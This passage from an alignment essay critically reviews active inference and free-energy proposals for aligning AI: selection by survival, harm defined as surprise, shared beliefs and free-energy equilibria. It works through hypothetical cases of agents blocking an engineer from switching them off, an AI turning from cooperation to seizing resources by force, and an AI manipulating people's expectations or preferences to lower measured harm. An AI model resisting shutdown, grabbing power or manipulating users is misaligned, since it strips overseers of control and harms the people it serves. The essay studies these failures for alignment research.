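Some critics think the principle is too static even for biology. Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* that it can't fully explain the purposive behaviour of living things, because it equates survival with showing the same "most likely" pattern over time. A caterpillar that always returned to the typical states of a caterpillar would never become a butterfly. The 2022 paper answers that the principle might describe systems that keep moving between patterns without settling into any of them, though it reported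 no existing models of this kind. Better models of change would help to explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, but they would apply equally to a cruel person becoming kind and a kind person becoming cruel.

### What keeps an AI in existence?

A chatbot's typical states are the outputs that its training made likely, and it has no body temperature to maintain. Its developer keeps it running for as long as doing so seems worth the cost. That decision depends largely on customers and competitors, so the AI systems that persist tend to be those that people use and copy.

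This often works in people's favour, because customers abandon an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. But people also return to things that are bad for them. Suppose two companion chatbots, one helpful and one addictive, start with the same number of users. If the helpful one grows by 5 per cent a month and the addictive one by 10 per cent, the addictive one will have about three times as many users after two years.

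Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He assumes that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic. Its definition of "selfish" doesn't require bad intentions. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI systems counts as selfish, because this reduces human control.

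The comparison with evolution is imperfect because genes mutate at random, while developers change their models on purpose and can withdraw even a popular one. Hendrycks proposes, among other remedies, carefully designing AI agents' motivations and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. These could change which systems survive, but people would have to decide which motivations to give the agents and which behavior to encourage.

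Freestone thinks rogue AI isn't a danger as long as an AI's survival and reproduction don't depend on the work people give it, but lists exceptions. Commercial AI's survival and reproduction already depend weakly on this work, because developers keep and build on the models that perform well.

### Every goal is a reason to stay switched on

Agents with very different goals often have reason to seek the same means, such as energy, money and continued operation. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Leventov proposes to formalise it with active inference by equating it with minimising expected free energy.

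An active inference agent scores its plans by their expected free energy over some future period, which for an AI might have no end. The total over an endless future is not finite, but the agent can still improve its prospects by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Resources and continued operation usually help with both, whatever the agent prefers.

In the earlier example, two agents with opposite preferences can control a hospital pump. Now an engineer is about to switch each agent off, and the agent could prevent this. Each agent can bring about the outcome it prefers with probability 0.95 if it stays on, but if it is switched off, the patient has an even chance of being stable.

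| Preferred probability of "patient stable" | Risk if the agent stays on | Risk if it goes off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.511 |

If ambiguity is the same either way, both agents have the same reason to stop the engineer. An inspector who saw one of them do so would learn nothing about which agent it was. A designer could also build a third agent that strongly prefers the engineer's decision to take effect. This agent might be the safest of the three and the first to be switched off, so surviving longest would be a poor sign of benevolence.

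Leventov also worries that an AI might come to believe, perhaps by reading the literature, that it is an agent that minimises free energy, and put this ahead of the preferences its designers gave it. The worry is speculative, and Leventov isn't sure that every advanced AI would be an active inference agent.

### An artificial ecology

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes selection by survival. It calls for an "OMEGA Shift" from optimising AI systems to cultivating them, and describes a design called RECLAIM, in which the free energy principle serves as the physics of a simulated world rather than as any agent's objective.

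The world is a grid inhabited by small neural networks, or units, each starting with between 5 and 50 nodes. Streams of data flow across the grid, and each unit tries to predict what will reach it next. Its energy changes at every step:

new energy = old energy + α × compression × data processed − β × computing cost − γ

compression = (size of the input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

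A unit gains energy by predicting accurately with few nodes, and loses energy by computing and, through γ, by existing. It dissolves when its energy reaches zero. When its energy passes a threshold, typically twice the starting amount, it can split and place a mutated copy in an empty neighbouring cell.

For example, suppose two units each start with an energy of 10 and use four active nodes to predict eight numbers. For both, α times the data processed is 1, and the two costs total 1.3 per step. A unit with a prediction error of 0.1 gains about 0.51 energy per step and can reproduce after 20 steps. A unit with an error of 1 loses about 0.56 per step and dissolves after 18.

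RECLAIM thus selects units that predict the data efficiently. The researcher chooses the data, which in the proposed experiment would be number sequences, text, random noise and waves. The researcher also sets the mutation rates, the parameters α, β and γ, and the activity level at which a node counts as active. Zare acknowledges that the energy equation is the selection criterion and that choosing its parameters is a consequential design decision. Zare stipulates the equation rather than deriving it from the free energy principle, and so avoids the dispute over whether that principle is universal.

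Zare calls this "alignment through physics". Units can't learn to flatter a human evaluator because there isn't one, and they can't exploit a gap between a reward and what people intended because the equation doesn't refer to human intentions. This would remove some failures of current AI training, but it would do so by giving up the attempt to specify what people want, so a unit that predicts well has no more reason to help people than to harm them.

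Zare hopes researchers can create conditions in which harmful behaviour uses too much energy to last. But the equation has no term for harm to people. A researcher who added one would have to define and measure harm, and units could then exploit any gap between the measurement and real harm.

Zare cites two earlier artificial ecologies, Tierra and Avida, in which programs that copied themselves competed for computing resources. The programs evolved cooperation and symbiosis, but also parasitism. RECLAIM is untested, and Zare doesn't claim that it guarantees safety. Zare makes six predictions for future experiments, including that units will specialise and learn to avoid random noise. None of these predictions is about how the units would treat people.

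### When does cooperation pay?

The best remaining argument that survival can supply good values is that cooperation often helps living things survive. Freestone describes glowing bacteria that live inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds them sugar, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. Perhaps AI systems and people could come to depend on each other in a similar way.

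This kind of cooperation lasts only while both sides benefit. Suppose an AI gains one unit of resources a month by cooperating with people, and each month the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of continuing. The AI can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units in total. If people would resist and it could seize only 5 units by force, cooperating is better for the AI. If it becomes powerful enough to seize 50, force is better, even though its preferences haven't changed.

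Freestone doubts that people would have anything to offer an AI far more capable than they are. At present, AI systems need people to run power stations, which gives a capable AI a reason to keep people around. That reason weakens as machines take over the work.

A built-in concern for others can also fail under pressure. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built simulated agents similar to Yoshida and Man's. In a simple one-step task, an agent switched from eating its food to passing it on only when the strength of its link to the partner's distress reached about 0.91. In a longer task, linked agents fetched food and carried it to their partners, and they stopped helping when Sanyal cut the link. But when the agents used energy faster, the link no longer guaranteed that they would rescue a partner.

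Even lasting dependence needn't lead to good treatment. Egg farmers depend on their hens, and feed and protect them for that reason. By the standard of persistence, domestic chickens are among the most successful birds on Earth, but many spend their lives in cages.

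## Can an AI be aligned by modelling what people prefer?

Farmers can keep hens alive without knowing what hens would like, and an AI that depended on people might keep them alive without knowing what they would like. A more direct approach to alignment is for the AI to learn what people prefer and act on it.

*The two conceptions of active inference* points out that active inference, in its most general form, leaves open where an agent's preferences come from. Da Costa and colleagues propose that an AI could get them from people. In their view, a person's model of the world already contains that person's preferences, so an AI that learned the model would also learn what the person wants, without anyone having to write it in by hand. This is the most developed proposal of its kind.

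### Harm as surprise

Da Costa and colleagues measure how well things are going for a person by the evidence for that person's own model of the world:

well-being = log P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data the person has at a given moment, which may include past and present sensations, actions and internal states. P(d) is the probability the person's model assigns to those data, so harm equals surprise. If someone's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a hot morning coffee and 0.05 to a cold one, the hot cup causes 0.05 nats of harm and the cold one 3.00. In practice, an AI would approximate this surprise with free energy.

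Being aligned with someone then means behaving in ways that are probable under that person's model. A user expects a helpful assistant to book the flight they asked for, so an assistant that books a different one is surprising and to that extent misaligned.

Da Costa and colleagues give two reasons to accept the definition of harm. Equations that use it reproduce patterns that biologists have observed in groups of organisms under harm, and other researchers in active inference already use similar definitions. But in one of the papers they cite for the second reason, *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (2022), Smith, Varshney and colleagues say it is probably too simple to equate human well-being with low free energy in the present, as the definition does. They do see a fairly direct link between well-being and *expected*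 free energy, because people who keep failing to get what they prefer are likely to feel helpless.

Smith and colleagues conclude that low free energy is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to report high well-being. One reason is that the belief that best explains a person's experiences may be a miserable one, such as "I am worthless". Someone who comes home exhausted may also have high free energy at the level of the body and still feel good about being a hard worker. In experiments where people win rewards, their happiness rises more when the reward is more surprising. At the time, nobody had tested the connection between free energy and well-being against established measures of well-being.

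### Learning someone else's model

Da Costa and colleagues call an agent "empathetic" if it models other agents and their mental states as well as the objects around it. Such an agent would watch what a person sees and does, then infer a model of the world in which those actions make sense. Psychiatric researchers already do this when they fit a generative model to a patient's choices in a simple game.

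Modelling what someone prefers is much easier if the agent can assume that the person's model is the same as its own. An AI can't safely assume this about people, just as a teacher can't assume it about a pupil, so the AI would have to learn the structure of their models too. When several desires would explain the same behaviour, watching people is not enough to tell which desire they have, so *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) recommends that machines ask them questions.

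### A First Law in one equation

Once an AI can estimate a person's harm, it needs a reason to reduce it. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their version gives an AI the following score for an action a, where lower is better:

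G(a) = KL[ P(FE | a, d) ‖ P(FE | d) ] + E[ −log P(o | FE, d) ]

FE is the free energy of the person the AI is meant to protect, and stands for that person's harm. The data the AI has so far is d, and what it will observe is o. The first term, the risk, compares the harm the AI predicts if it takes action a, P(FE | a, d), with the harm it prefers, P(FE | d). Although P(FE | d) is written like a forecast, it is a target. The second term, the ambiguity, is the AI's average uncertainty about what it will observe, given how much harm the person suffers.

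Suppose a household robot's target is a 0.95 probability of low harm and a 0.05 probability of high harm. If it interrupts a phone call to ask about dinner, it predicts a 0.5 probability of high harm, which gives a risk of 0.83 nats. If it waits, it predicts a 0.1 probability of high harm, which gives a risk of 0.02 nats.

Da Costa and colleagues expect the ambiguity term to make such a robot ask people questions, but this doesn't always follow from the equation. Suppose the robot can ask "Is everything all right?", to which the person always replies "Fine" out of politeness, or "Shall I stop?", which gets an accurate answer nine times in ten. The first reply reveals nothing, but its ambiguity is zero because it never varies. The reply to the second question has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats because it is sometimes wrong. If the risks are equal, the robot will choose the useless question. It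 would choose the useful one if the score rewarded information gained.

Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey people and to protect itself, unless this conflicts with a higher law. Da Costa and colleagues think a robot could learn both from the First Law. Disobedience surprises people who expect obedience, and this surprise counts as harm. A robot that no longer exists can't protect anyone. But such a robot would disobey an order if it thought the person would be better off. Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what these robots can do until the robots understand people well enough, though somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

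### What the designers still have to choose

The free energy principle doesn't determine the target distribution over harm. Da Costa and colleagues say one could get a version of the First Law by designing this distribution to make low harm more probable than high harm. They suggest a probability that falls exponentially as harm rises, or a threshold of acceptable well-being. They add that the AI might learn its preferences over time, but it would still need some reason to learn to prefer low harm to high harm.

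The designers also have to choose whose harm counts, because the equation is the same whoever the AI protects. Suppose an AI controls a hospital pump and protects the patient's heir instead of the patient. If the heir's model assigns "patient unstable" a probability of 0.9, the AI can minimise the heir's harm by withholding the drug.

Da Costa and colleagues suggest that it may be better to protect all agents, not just humans. But that would include protecting the software agent that prefers the patient to be unstable. Its model gives "patient stable" a probability of 0.1, so the harm to it is 2.30 nats whenever the patient is stable.

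An AI that protects several people needs a joint target distribution over their harms. One option Da Costa and colleagues describe is to use the same distribution for each person and multiply the probabilities. Even though everyone gets the same distribution, its shape affects how the AI shares out harm. Suppose one plan causes two people 1 nat of harm each, while another causes one of them 1.9 nats and the other none. If probability falls exponentially with harm, only the total matters, so the AI prefers the second plan. If probability is proportional to e^(−harm²), the even split is five times as probable as the uneven one under the target. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of joint distribution a complex ethical and societal question beyond the scope of their paper.

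It isn't clear that we can compare harm between people in nats. Someone who distinguishes ten equally likely kinds of tea has a surprise of 2.30 nats with every cup, while someone who always gets tea and notices only that it is tea has a surprise of zero. Distinguishing more kinds of tea doesn't make the first person worse off. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that the estimate of harm depends on how finely the AI's model of a person divides up the world, and propose choosing the model that best balances accuracy against simplicity. That is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't make two people's scores comparable.

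Another choice is how far ahead the AI should look. By default, it estimates the time horizon of the person it protects and adopts that. A toddler's horizon may be a few minutes, so an AI that protected only the toddler could ignore anything that would hurt the child next week. Da Costa and colleagues recognise this problem and expect an AI protecting several people to adopt the longest of their horizons. This would help the toddler if the AI also protected the parents, but adults also fail to foresee many things.

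### Understanding people and caring about them

Da Costa and colleagues point out that their definition of alignment also fits a rock. Someone who walks past a rock every day might expect it to stay where it is with a probability of 0.9999, so the surprise when it does is 0.0001 nats. If a good assistant does what its user expects 95 per cent of the time, the surprise is 0.05 nats when it succeeds and 3.00 nats when it fails. The rock is therefore better aligned by this measure, even though it doesn't help anyone.

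People expect different things of rocks and assistants, so we could judge an assistant by a person's model of *helpful* behaviour. That would exclude the rock, but only because someone has specified that the AI should be helpful. A system can also be good for people without understanding them. Da Costa and colleagues mention our gut bacteria, which generally do us good without modelling our minds, and discuss such cases under the name "free-energy equilibria".

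An agent that understands people won't necessarily be kind to them either. Da Costa and colleagues warn that a hostile agent could use a good model of other agents to manipulate or deceive them. A confidence trickster, for example, asks questions to learn what the victim wants. Da Costa and colleagues therefore say that the key might be to "prescribe" that the agent's actions be benevolent.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested the difference between understanding and caring in simulations. Two agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent chose its moves using

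G(social) = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where G(self) and G(other) are the agent's own expected points and its partner's, with a minus sign so that lower is better. The researchers set the weight λ by hand. They then compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds, pairing each with another of its own kind:

| Does it learn to predict its partner? | Weight on the partner's points | Rounds in which both cooperated |
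|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0% |
| Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.6 | 95% |

Learning to predict a partner produced no cooperation unless the agent gave weight to the partner's points. When the agent did, learning increased cooperation slightly. For agents with a weight of 0.4 and a cooperative partner, it raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated from 47 to 53 per cent.

If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so cooperating raises the agent's weighted score only if the weight λ is above 0.4. If the partner is certain to defect, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so the threshold is only 0.2. An agent with a weight of 0.6 will therefore usually cooperate even with a partner who always defects. In the simulations, such an agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and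 scored nothing while its partner scored 5 points a round.

The simulations don't test Da Costa and colleagues' definition of harm, because Albarracin and colleagues measured the partner's welfare in points instead of surprise. Better thinking did sometimes lead to better behaviour in the simulations. When agents with a weight of 0.3 faced a partner that copied their previous move, planning two moves ahead instead of one raised their cooperation from 47 to 95 per cent. Cooperation benefited these agents because the partner rewarded it on the next move. Albarracin and colleagues say their model can show what caring about a partner does, but not where the caring comes from.

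### Someone who expects to be mistreated

An AI built to reduce harm may still act wrongly because of how harm is defined. A woman whose family has mistreated her for years might have a model that gives mistreatment a probability of 0.9 and kindness 0.1. By the definition, she would suffer 2.30 nats of harm when someone is kind to her and 0.11 when someone mistreats her.

An AI that follows the First Law equation would then have a reason to mistreat her. Suppose the AI's preferred probability for each level of harm is proportional to e^(−harm), which is one form of the exponential decay that Da Costa and colleagues suggest. Harm is the negative logarithm of the woman's own probability, so e^(−harm) equals that probability, and the AI's target matches her expectations. If the AI can bring about either outcome with certainty, kindness has a risk of 2.30 nats and mistreatment has a risk of 0.11.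 If both actions also have the same ambiguity, an AI that chooses actions with probability proportional to e^−G will mistreat her nine times in ten.

Proponents would answer that this example gets the woman's model wrong, because in active inference a model describes how things should be from the agent's perspective. *A World unto Itself* (2019), a paper on human communication, likewise describes organisms as models of what "ought" to be the case, given the kind of creature they are. On this reading, her model would give kindness a high probability because she wants it, however rarely she gets it.

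But she also has to predict what her family will do. If her model gives kindness a probability of 0.9, she will keep walking into situations she ought to foresee. Byrnes argues more generally in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. A refugee may long to go home but think it will never happen, and a patient may expect pain after an operation and dread it. Byrnes calls this common sense and thinks it conflicts with the foundations of active inference.

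Byrnes also thinks the brain needs at least partly different methods to correct its predictions and to choose its actions. After a wrong prediction, the brain can see what it should have predicted, but the outcome of a bad action doesn't show which other action would have been best.

Some proponents, including Champion and colleagues, distinguish beliefs from desires. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying agency in AI systems, says the theory preserves the traditional distinction between beliefs, which aim to fit the world, and desires, which aim to change it.

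Measuring harm by the woman's preferences fixes the example. If she predicts kindness with probability 0.1 but prefers it with probability 0.9, kindness scores 0.11 and mistreatment 2.30. However, harm then measures how far she is from getting what she wants, rather than how surprising the data are under her model of the world. This is close to the old idea that well-being consists in satisfying one's preferences. It may be a better definition of harm, but it doesn't come from the free energy principle.

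The fix also makes the AI's task harder. Da Costa and colleagues rely on the idea that "expectations are preferences", which would let an AI learn how to be aligned with a person just by learning that person's world model. If expectations and preferences differ, an AI could know exactly what the woman expects from her family and still not know what she wants from them.

### Could the AI change what people expect?

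If harm depends on people's expectations, an AI can reduce harm by changing those expectations instead of the world. Suppose a man expects kind treatment with a probability of 0.9, but his employer mistreats him. His harm is 2.30 nats. The AI can challenge the employer, which works 60 per cent of the time, or persuade the man that this is how employers behave, which always works. If he comes to expect mistreatment with a probability of 0.9, his harm falls to 0.11 nats.

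If the AI prefers low harm with a probability of 0.9 and high harm with 0.1, the risk is 0.31 nats for challenging the employer and 0.11 nats for persuading the man. It therefore favours persuading him, if it measures harm by whatever model he has afterwards. Da Costa and colleagues recognise a similar danger, noting that a benevolent agent might manipulate people to improve their well-being, as people do when they tell white lies.

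Measuring harm by preferences instead of predictions wouldn't remove the problem, because preferences can change too. Smith and colleagues describe a model of how some people get used to stress. When nothing a person does brings the preferred outcome closer, their last resort is to weaken the preference. The stress then fades, but the person may stay in an unhealthy relationship.

For example, suppose someone prefers kindness with a probability of 0.9 but predicts that a partner will be kind only 20 per cent of the time. The risk of staying is 1.36 nats. If the preference weakens to 0.5, the risk falls to 0.19, although the partner's behaviour hasn't changed. An AI could therefore lower this number by encouraging the person to care less about kindness.

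A designer could prevent this by measuring future harm against the preferences people have today, so that talking someone out of a preference would not reduce the measured harm. But the AI would then also hold people to preferences they might be glad to change. If years of mistreatment have taught the woman to want very little, helping her to want more would not count as a benefit. The designer therefore has to decide which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable. The free energy principle can't settle this, because it applies equally to a person who has been manipulated and to one who has thought things through.

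### An AI that seeks harm

The First Law equation works equally well for an AI that tries to harm people. Da Costa and colleagues' target makes low harm more probable than high harm. Reversing that preference gives an AI that still learns people's models and estimates the harm to them, but prefers the harm to be high.

Its target can be proportional to e^(+harm), as long as the designer limits how high harm can go, as with the number of paperclips. With just two outcomes, kindness and mistreatment, the two versions of the AI behave as follows:

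| Person | Chance of kindness from the AI that avoids harm | Chance of kindness from the AI that seeks harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expects kindness with probability 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Expects mistreatment with probability 0.9 | 10% | 90% |

The AI that seeks harm is a danger to the person who expects kindness, but the woman who expects mistreatment is better off with it, because kindness harms her by this definition and so the AI would be kind to her. The designers therefore have to make the AI prefer low harm and also define "harm" as something that is actually bad for people, and the principle guarantees neither.

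Albarracin and colleagues also gave the partner's points a negative weight, so that an agent valued its partner's losses. Both agents then defected in every round. Purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds, so spite and indifference looked almost the same in this game. They would look different in a game where a player could give up points to hurt the other and gain nothing in return, since only a spiteful agent would do so.

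### What the proposal adds

Da Costa and colleagues' equation makes it easier to see what the designers have chosen. If a company publishes a target distribution over harm, instead of saying only that its AI will benefit humanity, critics can see specific choices to disagree with, such as whose harm counts, how the AI combines different people's harm and how much worse it rates 4 nats than 2. They can also check what "harm" means by working out examples like the woman who expects mistreatment.

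The proposal also offers a way to learn people's preferences in detail. Nobody could write down everything a household robot should know about when to interrupt a phone call, but the robot could learn much of this by watching people and asking them, while keeping track of its uncertainty. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a method that learns an agent's preferences from simulations of an expert. It also suggests modelling both the person's and the machine's preferences, which could help show where they differ.

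Separating beliefs from preferences may also help with finding faults. According to *Active Inference*, if an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model, not how it makes decisions. An engineer whose robot keeps interrupting phone calls could check whether it predicts that people won't mind, or predicts their annoyance but gives it too little weight. More data about people might correct a false belief, but the engineer would have to change the weight.

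Albarracin and colleagues think that their distinction between predicting and caring would hold in any system that represents the two separately, whether or not it uses active inference. They argue that active inference adds a single scale on which an agent can trade off its own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of learning more about the partner. They also point to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from outside active inference in which a robot must infer a person's reward function. The robot and the person share that reward by definition, so the designers have decided in advance that the robot should pursue what the person wants.

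## Would shared beliefs make the goals of people and AI systems agree?

The replies so far were about how a single AI might have good values. Some proponents of active inference think alignment is a property of groups. They argue that if people and AI systems come to share a model of the world, their goals will also agree.

Leventov argues in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* that, in theory, people and AI systems would make the same predictions and plans if they agreed on the facts and reasoned by the same principles. Nobody would then need to align their goals separately.

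Shared beliefs sometimes lead people and AI systems to agree, because many disagreements about what to do are really about facts. Suppose an AI recommends a drug because it lacks the information that the drug reacts badly with another medicine the patient takes. The doctor points this out, and the AI changes its recommendation. Sharing the fact produced agreement only because both had the goal of helping the patient recover.

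Correcting a hostile agent's false belief can make it do more harm. Suppose the hostile agent on the hospital pump wrongly thinks the drug will make the patient unstable. It then gives the drug about 88 per cent of the time, which happens to be what the patient needs. If a doctor corrects the mistake, the two agree about what the drug does, but the agent now gives it only about 12 per cent of the time and the patient is worse off.

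### Six people and an elephant

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes a network in which people and AI systems pool their beliefs. It illustrates the idea with a person locked alone in a large dark room, who would feel a tail, some legs and a trunk, and eventually infer that an elephant was there. If five friends were also spread around the room, all calling out what they felt, the group would work it out much faster.

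Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance of an elephant, and each thing they feel is five times as likely if there is an elephant as if there isn't. One person's evidence raises the probability to 4.8 per cent. Six people's combined evidence raises it to 99.4 per cent, provided that they are honest and their observations are independent. They also need to mean the same thing by "trunk", a kind of common ground that Friston and colleagues stress.

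Friston and colleagues also claim that any group of such agents will come to share a model, or at least parts of one, by interacting. Each agent tries to make its world predictable, and other agents are easier to predict if they think as it does. They cite numerical experiments that illustrate this, but also work in which agents prefer certain kinds of partner and form echo chambers, so a population may end up with several models instead of one. *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups* (Hoey, 2021) studies groups in which each member tries to align both with the group and with its own model. The equilibria these groups reach depend on how much variety their model can handle.

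In Friston and colleagues' account, shared goals come from shared narratives, which come from shared models. But suppose one of the six people in the dark room is a poacher and another is a game warden. Both are now 99.4 per cent sure that there is an elephant, but the poacher wants its tusks and the warden wants to protect it. The others have also given the poacher a good idea of where the tusks are.

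People who spend time together do influence each other's preferences as well as their beliefs, as a defender could point out, but it matters whose preferences change. Suppose a person gives "my messages stay private" a preferred probability of 0.9 and an AI gives it 0.1. Each day, the person moves 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's preference, and the AI moves 10 per cent of the way towards the person's. After a week they nearly agree, at about 0.3, mainly because the person now cares much less about privacy.

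### The last seat on the plane

A commenter on Leventov's post raised a simpler problem. Two copies of an agent have the same beliefs and, in a sense, the same goals, but they have to compete if they are in a place with only enough resources for one.

For example, Ann and Ben each have an AI assistant, and both assistants are trying to book the last seat on a flight. The assistants agree on how many seats are left, how the booking system works and what Ann and Ben want. Each gives a preferred probability of 0.9 to its own user getting the seat and 0.1 to the other user getting it. The risk terms, in nats, are:

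| Who gets the seat | Risk for Ann's assistant | Risk for Ben's assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |
| Ben | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

Whatever lowers one assistant's risk raises the other's by the same amount. If the assistants found a second flight that suited Ben just as well, the conflict would disappear, but only because there would be enough seats for both. When there is only one seat, agreeing on more facts doesn't resolve the conflict.

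People and AI systems can share a model that contains only facts and still want incompatible things. If the model also contains preferences, their goals may agree, but then the shared-beliefs reply depends on assuming that they share preferences.

Sharing beliefs is easy to confuse with sharing goals because Friston and colleagues count an agent's preferences as part of its generative model, so "sharing a model" could mean either. They say that interacting agents will share at least some parts of a model, which leaves open whether those parts include preferences. Leventov's essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* similarly describes goals as beliefs about one's own preferences. Ann's assistant and Ben's can hold exactly the same beliefs about what Ann prefers, even though only Ann's assistant is trying to get it for her.

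I think Leventov's best answer to the commenter would be that ethics is among the principles he wants people and AI systems to share. If both assistants accept that the seat should go to whoever needs it more, and Ann is flying to see her dying father, both will try to book it for Ann. But they agree because of the ethical principle, which didn't come from the free energy principle. It also has to be the right kind of ethical principle, because if both assistants accept "always put your own user first", they will still fight over the seat. And if people and AI systems shared a cruel ethics, their goals might agree perfectly and still be terrible.

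### What is a free-energy equilibrium?

Perhaps people and AI systems don't need the same goals, as long as they can settle into an arrangement that none of them has reason to disrupt. One such arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others kept theirs.

*Free-Energy Equilibria*, a 2024 workshop paper by David Hyland and others, adapts this idea to agents that minimise free energy. Each agent has a policy, which is the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent could lower its free-energy score by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

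Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, works out what this means for a game in which everyone acts once. Each agent's score, where lower is better, is

score = KL[ policy ‖ habit ] − β × expected utility

The habit is the policy the agent starts with, and the KL divergence is the cost of departing from it. The number β sets how much weight the agent gives to utility compared with this cost. The best policy for an agent, given what the others do, is

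probability of an action ∝ habitual probability × exp(β × expected utility of the action)

An agent with a β of zero follows its habit, while an agent with a large β nearly always takes the action with the highest expected utility. As β grows without limit, free-energy equilibria therefore approach Nash equilibria. Hyland shows that a game in which everyone acts once always has at least one free-energy equilibrium. It is an open question whether longer games with hidden information always have one.

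Hyland's equilibrium results assume that every agent knows the rules of the game, how the others will act, and what utility each agent gets from every outcome. This is about as much agreement on the facts as Leventov could want. But the agents' goals can be completely opposed, because Hyland builds each agent's preferences from its own utility function, and the theory allows any utility function.

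Hyland's framework can also represent agents with preferences about what happens to others, such as empathy or a dislike of inequality, but the modeller has to include those preferences. According to Hyland, how a group of agents becomes a collective with coherent beliefs, desires and intentions is a "largely unsolved" problem.

### Stable but unfair

An arrangement can also be stable because one side dominates the other. Suppose an AI that runs a data centre shares a power line with the people of a nearby town. Each side can insist on a full supply or give way. If both give way, each gets a utility of 3. If only one side insists, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both insist, the line fails and both get 0.

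If neither side starts with a habit of insisting or giving way, and both have the same β, the following policies are equilibria:

| β | How often the AI insists | How often the town insists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| No limit (Nash equilibrium) | 100% | 0% |

When β is 1, the even split is the only equilibrium. When β is above 2, there are also equilibria in which one side usually gets its way. When β is 3, the AI gets an average utility of 3.66 and the town gets 1.08, although each would get 3 if both always gave way.

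The people of the town know that the AI will insist 93 per cent of the time, so insisting would give them an average of 0.28, while giving way gives them 1.14. They already understand the situation fully, so sharing more beliefs with the AI wouldn't improve their position. In the mirror-image equilibrium, the town dominates the AI, and in a third equilibrium each side insists half the time. All three satisfy the definition of a free-energy equilibrium.

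*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) makes the same point about real societies. Depending on where a group starts and how its members learn, it may settle into an equilibrium in which a few agents control the others, who are worse off for it. The paper calls for research into what makes some equilibria better for society than others, and how to steer towards the better ones. That research would need a standard for judging equilibria, which the definition of an equilibrium doesn't provide.

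One possible standard is the group's total free energy. *Free-Energy Equilibria* contrasts its equilibria with what happens when agents minimise their joint free energy, as a way to study cooperation. The two outcomes can differ. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) found that active inference agents playing games with several Nash equilibria don't necessarily minimise expected free energy for the group as a whole.

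On the power line, maximising total utility would favour both sides giving way, because the total would be 6, compared with 5 if the AI insisted. But if insisting gave the AI 8 instead of 4, the total would be highest when the AI took the power and left the town with 1. A designer who wanted to protect the town would have to give the town's utility more weight or guarantee it a minimum supply.

Counting only the value a coalition creates could be worse for people. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) defines each agent's utility as its negative free energy, and coalitions become exponentially more probable as their value rises. Suppose a coalition of AI systems has a value of 5 without people and 4 with them. If β, which multiplies value in the exponent, is 1, the coalition without people is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the one with them.

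Friston and colleagues want to avoid equilibria that resemble the relationship between predators and prey or that eliminate a healthy diversity of perspectives. They also argue that their network must protect people's individuality for "architectural reasons", since each person knows things nobody else does and a network of identical members would lose this knowledge.

This attempt to get a value out of the design itself gives the network a reason to keep people different from one another, but not necessarily a reason to treat them well. A spymaster also wants informants who know different things, but may care little about what happens to them. Friston and colleagues say that purely technical means can't resolve concerns about bias and existing hierarchies of power, and that some combination of social policies, regulations and ethical norms will probably be necessary.

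### Values in plain language

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* is unusually clear about where a system's values will come from. It proposes a hierarchy of agents built on large language models, in which each agent states its beliefs and preferences in separate sentences. When solving a puzzle, an agent might believe that rotating a pattern preserves its structure, and prefer simple solutions that pass every test. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, and human values form the outermost layer.

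So the values come from people. The same hierarchy would pass down the preferences of a gang of fraudsters, such as "pensioners transfer their savings to us". An inspector could read that sentence, whereas the same preference might be very hard to find in a table of numbers or a neural network. This helps only if the sentences an agent writes down guide its behaviour.

The agents would also check their own reasoning. Free energy has several mathematically equivalent formulas, and an agent would interpret two of them in words, then revise its analysis until the interpretations agreed. This might catch careless mistakes, but a fraudster's agent could pass the check while reasoning consistently about how to steal.

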